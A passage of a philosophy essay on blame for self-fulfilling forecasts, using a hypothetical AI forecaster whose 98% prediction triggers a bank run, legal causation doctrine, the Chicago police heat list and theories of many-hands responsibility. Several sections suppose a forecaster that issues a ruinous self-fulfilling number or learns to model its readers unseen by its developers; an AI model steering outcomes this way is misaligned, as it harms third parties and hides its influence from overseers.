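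Sharadin also dislikes the term "performative prediction", because it suggests that the model does something, when really "we are doing something with the model". That fits both cases, since the news service publishes the number, using a forecaster people selected or a rule people wrote.

### When nobody writes one

The strongest case for a responsibility gap is one in which nobody wrote a rule for choosing between the forecasts and the training didn't favour either. The program started its search at 50% because it needed some starting number. The analyst chose 98% over 5%, but nobody in this case preferred the ruinous forecast.

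But failing to choose can be wrong. People are to blame for an omission if they had a duty to act, could have acted, and knew or should have known what might happen if they didn't. If a signalman goes home without setting the points for the next train and it crashes as a result, he can't excuse himself by saying that he never chose its track, because choosing it was his job.

The developers seem to be in a similar position. They could have added a rule in a few lines of code, and they were supplying a system that would have to settle on one number or another. They also can't easily say they couldn't have known. In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues gave an example of a bank run with three self-consistent forecasts, and by 2026 both Bengio and colleagues and Heitzig were calling for people to settle such choices in advance.

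Some developers might leave the choice open on purpose, hoping that nobody could be said to have made it. This is no better than tossing a coin. If the program is equally likely to publish 5% or 98%, the bank's chance of failing is 51.5%, when the developers could have kept it at 5%. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to ruin another person, when they could have chosen not to, is to blame if that person is ruined.

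Developers who never thought about the problem are less to blame, because their fault is carelessness. If culpable ignorance excuses them even partly, some of the analyst's share of the blame still falls on no one. Leaving the choice to accident is therefore a blameworthy omission, but blaming developers for it does not always close the gap, only narrows it.

Developers who try to write a good rule can also get it wrong by accident. Suppose they tell the Scaffold to find the forecasts with the smallest mismatch and choose the least harmful of them, but it checks only multiples of ten. Publishing 0% or 10% gives a true chance of 5%, a mismatch of five points. Publishing 100% gives a true chance of 98%, a mismatch of two points. The Scaffold never checks 5%, so it publishes 100% and starts the run. Testing would reveal this, so the developers are at fault, though only for a programming mistake.

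If the Predictor wrongly replied that a run would also follow a low forecast, the Scaffold would have no harmless forecast to choose. But the argument for unassigned blame would also be weaker, because the analyst was to blame for submitting 98% despite knowing that 5% was both true and harmless. A system that calculates that the bank will fail whatever the service publishes has not identified the harm as needless.

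So the gap is most troubling when the system has worked out both forecasts and the effects of each, and still issues the ruinous one. If the system has a separate Scaffold, this means the selection rule was bad, missing or faulty. People are usually to blame for that, except when testing as thorough as anyone could expect misses a fault.

But many forecasters have no Scaffold. If they have a selection rule, it is somewhere in the weights, and nobody wrote it or can read it. Developers can't yet use the Scientist AI instead because it isn't finished, and even consequence-invariant training would only remove the reward for starting runs. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't prohibit it, and that it may still happen incidentally.

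These developers have a better excuse for not having written a rule into the forecaster, but they and the news service can still add a rule about which of its forecasts to publish. The service could hold back any forecast of 40% or more about a bank with healthy accounts until someone has found out why the number is so high. This selection rule is crude and would delay some real warnings, but nobody needs to understand the weights to use it. A service that publishes every number automatically has chosen not to use even this simple check.

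## Whether those who act on a forecast take over the blame

A forecast can empty a bank only if depositors read it, believe it and withdraw their money. The news service could therefore argue that the depositors caused the bank to fail and that any blame belongs to them.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a second person's act normally relieves the first person of responsibility if the act is "free, deliberate, and informed" and exploits a situation the first person created, so long as the two aren't working together. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, describes how the House of Lords relied on this principle in a case where a drug user injected himself and died. The judges held that the supplier hadn't caused the death, because the user had made his own decision.

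Honoré defended the principle in the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. A student who passes an exam usually couldn't have done it without parents, teachers and whoever paid the fees. If the pass were equally their achievement, it would no longer be specially the student's. Honoré thought people would lose part of their sense of who they are if they had to share all their successes and failures in this way.

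Courts don't easily shift the blame from one person to someone who acts later. According to the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later person must have a motive that the first didn't supply, and must be seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm. They also must not be acting under threat, out of necessity or under a legal duty.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected Hart and Honoré's test. He thought that one person can cause another's voluntary act, and that the more expectable a reaction is, the less it relieves the person who provoked it of blame. *Novus Actus and Beyond*, which sides with Feinberg, takes him to count a reaction as expectable if it is just what people would do, or if the first person had special information that it would happen. A forecaster that models its readers produces that kind of information. On Feinberg's principle, the better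 it predicts depositors' reactions, the harder it is to blame the depositors if you know what it calculated.

### Depositors, patrols and doctors

A depositor with $10,000 in the bank might stand to lose half of it if the bank failed. Once the forecast gives a 98% chance of failure, leaving the money there means an expected loss of $4,900, while withdrawing it takes an hour in a queue. The depositor withdraws it deliberately, but does so because of the forecast, and protecting one's savings isn't a fault. Under the courts' conditions, the depositor therefore doesn't take over responsibility.

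The ruling in *Pagett, Regina v* (1983) supports this. A man in a shoot-out with the police held another person in front of him as a shield, and the police returned fire and killed that person. The judges considered whether the police's gunfire was "so independent of the act of the accused" that it alone should count as the cause, and decided that it wasn't. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 2 Interactive key cases* says that under this ruling, a reasonable act of self-defence doesn't break the causal chain.

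Depositors who withdraw their money are also acting reasonably to protect themselves, so the bank's failure remains a consequence of publishing the forecast. But that doesn't make the editor as bad as the gunman, who knew he was putting someone in the line of fire. The editor's blame still depends on what the editor knew or should have known.

Some users would take over much of the blame. Suppose a speculator who has bet against the bank sees the forecast, knows the bank is sound, and spreads a false story about missing money to make sure of the run. The speculator fits Hart and Honoré's formula exactly. But if a company's software moves the company's cash out of any bank with a forecast above 40%, the formula doesn't apply to the software, because it isn't a responsible agent. Any blame for the withdrawal goes to the people who set up the software, and they may have been as prudent as the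 other depositors.

Police who patrol a predicted crime hotspot are under less pressure than depositors. A constable sent there is following orders, but the commander could have chosen another area. Suppose the extra patrols lead to arrests for minor offences that officers would have missed elsewhere. The commander's choice was free but may not have been informed, because the commander, like Captain Deployment, may not realise that the patrols are producing the figures that seem to justify them. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* distinguishes between changing the thing predicted and changing how people measure it. Extra officers may record more offences without changing how residents behave.

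That isn't much of an excuse for a police force, which writes the crime reports itself and is better placed than the developers to notice the effect. The commander's ignorance means that the developers keep their share of the blame, but the commander may also deserve some. Similarly, according to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, the police could be liable for negligently killing the human shield even though their shot didn't relieve the gunman of responsibility.

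Doctors who withdraw life support seem the most likely to take over the blame. King and Mertens describe a patient in a coma whose tests predict a "poor outcome", meaning death or a severe disorder of consciousness. The medical team withdraws life support because of this prognosis, and the patient dies, which makes the prognosis true. The decision was free and deliberate, and it was informed in that everyone understood the withdrawal would lead to death.

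But the doctors didn't know whether the prognosis was right. Suppose a test gives a hundred patients a poor prognosis, and ten of them would have recovered on life support. If doctors withdraw life support from all hundred, all hundred die, and the test has a perfect record. The doctors are responsible for deciding that life support should end for a patient with no real prospect of recovery. The test's developers may still be responsible for its mistake about the ten who would have recovered. If the doctors trust the test more because of its record, some of the later deaths become their fault too.

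It would be strange if the developers were less responsible because the doctors were conscientious. *Novus Actus and Beyond* makes a similar point about a woman who attacked a former lover with acid, leaving him in constant pain with no hope of improvement. He asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful, and doctors there gave him a fatal injection. It argues that the doctors' careful decision shouldn't relieve the attacker of responsibility for his death, because people want doctors to be as deliberate and informed as possible. The jury seems to have been less sure, since it convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent but not of murder.

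### Only predicting, and only relying on a prediction

The makers of a forecaster can say, like the data scientists, that they only predicted the harm, and its users can say, like Captain Deployment, that they only relied on the prediction. Both excuses depend on what King and Mertens call a process mistake, since neither side notices its own influence on the outcome.

A forecaster that models its own influence doesn't make this mistake, and that changes what the excuses are worth.

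If the developers deliberately built the forecaster to estimate readers' reactions, their excuse is very weak. They can still truthfully say that they only made a prediction, but that prediction took its own effect into account. The news service may then have a stronger excuse, if the developers let it believe that the number described the bank's accounts.

A famous school experiment had the same structure. In 1968 the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported giving children at an elementary school an intelligence test and telling the teachers that it showed who was about to "bloom". They picked about 20% of the children at random and told the teachers that these children would make remarkable progress. Eight months later, the chosen children had gained significantly more on the same test than the others. The usual explanation is that the teachers treated them differently.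 King and Mertens point out that the teachers made a process mistake but the researchers didn't, because they had set out to induce the teachers' mistake. That gave the teachers a good excuse if the other children missed out on attention, but it didn't excuse the researchers.

The developers are like these researchers if they know what the forecaster calculates and keep quiet about it, though they may not want the bank to fail. If they tell the news service, it loses its excuse as well. But a forecaster might learn to model its readers without the developers knowing. Then the developers and the news service can both sincerely plead a process mistake, although the machine made none, and again nobody seems to bear the analyst's share of the blame. Better training for the editor, or closer contact between the editor and the developers, would help only if one of them could find out what the machine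 had calculated.

King and Mertens also argue that a fully informed group can't deliberately bring about a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its members would no longer be treating the forecast as a prediction. That is plausible for a committee, which can decide what to do, but it doesn't apply to a bank run. Even if every depositor knew that the bank was sound and that only the forecast had put it in danger, each would still have a good reason to withdraw, because the others probably would. That reason, rather than ignorance, is the depositors' main excuse, and explaining the forecast to them wouldn't take it away.

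### The Chicago heat list

In mid-2013, two uniformed police officers and several other people came to Robert McDaniel's door in Austin, a Chicago neighbourhood with a high murder rate. McDaniel was 22 and had been arrested for marijuana offences and street gambling, but never for a violent offence. According to The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021), the visitors told him that an algorithm had rated him more likely than 99.9% of Chicagoans to shoot someone or be shot. The rating did not distinguish between the two. A social worker offered to help him find a job, and the police warned that they would be watching him. A Chicago Tribune report from that year, as summarised by Knight Science Journalism, adds that a police commander told McDaniel that a friend of his had been killed and that the same could happen to him.

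Neighbours in Austin noticed that the police had come and gone without arresting anyone. According to McDaniel, officers began hanging around the shop where he worked and questioning his managers. They once had a safe there opened, found a little marijuana and charged him with possession. Friends stopped talking to him because they thought he was an informer. He agreed to appear in a German documentary about predictive policing, hoping to clear his name, but the film crew made people more suspicious.

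Some time after the filming, men he knew asked him whether he was a snitch, and he told them about the list. A day or two later, someone in a passing car shot him in the knee. He says someone connected to the gunman told him that a lot of people didn't believe his story. In August 2020, two people ambushed him in an alley near his home and shot him again. A surveillance camera recorded the second attack, but The Verge couldn't confirm the details of the first with police records. The claim that the list led to the shootings comes from McDaniel himself, and the police declined to comment on his case.

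If he is right, the forecast was self-fulfilling. The model predicted whether someone would be a "party to violence", which included victims, so both shootings would count as correct predictions. Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice* notes that some officers might take them as proof that the list worked.

The programme had serious faults apart from his case. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined the last two of the programme's six versions, both later than the one that listed McDaniel. Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, got a score, but a person who had been shot and never arrested did not. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores, which the department hadn't updated for almost two years. All sworn officers could see the scores. About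 16% of the people on the list were confirmed gang members, but one district commander thought about 95% were members or associates.

The division of work also made both excuses easy. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models and calculated the scores from data without names, and the police department then matched the scores to people. The researchers couldn't have known that they were sending anyone to McDaniel's door. Officers who used the scores often knew little about what went into them, and two commanders told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that they knew of no formal training.

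An evaluation by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that people on the first version of the list were no more or less likely than others to become victims of violence. Fortune (2016) reported that they were more likely to be arrested for gun violence, apparently because police used the list to look for suspects after a shooting. One of the evaluators thought the problem was how the department ran the programme, more than the idea of predicting violence. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

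If McDaniel's account is accurate, the people who shot him are fully to blame for doing so. A Techdirt reader commented that nobody else was to blame. Hart and Honoré's principle gives that view less support than it might seem to. The gunmen acted freely and meant to hurt him, but they were misinformed, and the police visits had helped give them their motive. It was also quite predictable that people would take a man the police kept visiting for an informer, in a neighbourhood where that is dangerous. The second shooting, which came seven years later and after a film crew had been involved, was much less predictable.

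The police were therefore probably at fault for exposing him to a danger they should have recognised. Unlike the depositors, they weren't protecting themselves from a loss, and they could have offered him help without arriving in uniform in front of his neighbours. Exposing him to danger was a lesser wrong than shooting him, and it doesn't reduce the blame the gunmen deserve.

This case gives little support to the idea of a responsibility gap. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model estimated the effects of a police visit, so it didn't replace anyone who had foreseen the shootings. A local officer who thought about the visit for a few minutes would have understood more about the risk than the model's output showed.

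### Ten thousand depositors

Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. A bank run is an extreme example. Suppose the bank has 10,000 depositors with equal savings and enough cash to repay 3,000 of them this week. After the forecast, all 10,000 ask for their money.

The usual legal test for a cause, whether the harm would have happened without it, can't be the whole truth here. The depositors together plainly caused the failure, but by this test none of them did, because if any one had stayed at home, 9,999 others would still have come.

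Honoré and others preferred a test that avoids this result. Under this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the harm. Any 3,001 withdrawals are enough to ruin the bank, and 3,000 aren't, so each depositor's withdrawal is a necessary part of many such sets. All 10,000 depositors therefore count as causes of the failure.

But a person can cause harm without being at fault, and each of the ten thousand depositors acted reasonably, so even together they bear no blame. In the case of the capsized ferry, several people had each neglected something. The news service can't reduce its own blame by citing the depositors' part in the failure, because none of the blame has passed to them. The service also contributed more than any one depositor, since its decision to publish raised the chance of failure from 5% to 98%.

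The service would have a better argument if ten rivals had published the same forecast in the same minute, because each could then say that the bank would have failed anyway. But if they were all careless, none of them could use the others as an excuse. When two hunters independently shoot the same person at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal, both are legally responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts always impose liability when each of several culpable people did enough to cause the harm alone.

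### Responsibility for the gap itself

Some theorists treat many hands as a mathematical problem about procedures. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, count someone as responsible for a bad outcome only if they had a course of action that would have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. In one example, two factories each hold 20 kg of waste, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. If both factories decide at the same time and both dump their waste, neither is responsible, because the other's waste would have killed the fish anyway.

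Part of the remedy is to have people decide in turn, each knowing what the others have done. Give-way signs do this for drivers, and they make it clear who was responsible for a crash. But taking turns doesn't always close the gap. Suppose a bank has three depositors and can repay only one of them. Ann decides first, then Ben, then Cara.

| Who withdraws | Who could have guaranteed the bank's survival? |
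|---|---|
| Ben and Cara | Ben or Cara |
| Ann and Cara | Cara |
| Ann and Ben | Nobody |
| All three | Nobody |

Ann can't guarantee that the bank survives, because the other two might both withdraw after her. Once she has withdrawn, Ben can't guarantee it either, and once both have withdrawn, Cara can't save the bank. So there is a gap in responsibility whenever Ann and Ben both withdraw.

But Ann could have prevented the gap. If she had left her money in the bank, the others could have ruined it only by both withdrawing, and either of them could then have saved it. Ben could also have prevented the gap, by leaving the decision to Cara. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for nobody being responsible. There can also be a second-order gap, with third-order responsibility for that, and so on. They prove that if n agents each act once, in turn, somebody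 is always responsible at order n or lower.

The theorem doesn't prove that someone is always to blame, because being able to prevent a gap is far from enough to deserve blame for it. Ann, for example, was only protecting her savings. The theorem also assumes that everyone knows what has happened so far, and the agent it identifies could be a machine. For large procedures, it is also hard in practice to check whether responsibility up to a given order is enough to close the gap, because each further order adds two more layers of possible choices and replies.

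The definition also implies that the editor isn't responsible at any order. Suppose the editor decides whether to publish before Ann, Ben and Cara decide whether to withdraw. Whatever the editor does, the depositors can still ruin the bank, so the editor can't guarantee its survival. Nor can the editor guarantee that someone else will be responsible if it fails. The same would be true of anyone whose only contribution was to persuade or frighten people.

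Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees's definition suits forecasts better. As Jiang and Naumov report it, a person is responsible if they failed to take the action that would have been most effective in preventing the outcome. The editor could have done the most to prevent it by withholding the forecast, so the editor is responsible. Each depositor may also be responsible, for not doing the little that one person could, and escapes blame only because withdrawing was reasonable.

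Braham and van Hees studied group decisions like the three editors' vote on whether to publish. They proved that a group's decision procedure can avoid both gaps in responsibility and fragmented responsibility, where different people answer for different parts of the decision, only if one person dictates the result. A news service could meet that condition by giving one editor the final say on every alarming forecast. Nobody could then say the decision had been the committee's, but the service would lose the benefit of the other editors' votes, and the deciding editor might still not know about the run.

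The depositors can't have a dictator among them, but somebody else could act after them. Suppose a central bank may lend a sound bank enough cash to repay everyone. The central bank can then always prevent the failure, so it is responsible in Jiang and Naumov's sense if the bank fails. A regulator who could have given the central bank that power and didn't is second-order responsible. The regulator's formal position is the same as Ann and Ben's, but the regulator is much more blameworthy, because designing safe procedures is part of a regulator's job, while it isn't a depositor's job to give up their savings to protect a bank.

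The managers of the news service can also be responsible in this way, even if they have never heard of the bank. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference chair who assigns nobody to review a paper. The chair is responsible for the missing review, though they may never have seen the paper. Managers who let forecasts go out with nobody able to stop a dangerous one have made the same kind of mistake, and they could have known this before the forecaster made any forecasts. Their fault still differs from the analyst's because they didn't know that a run was coming. It is closer to the analyst's if they deliberately left the post empty so that nobody would have to answer for what was published.
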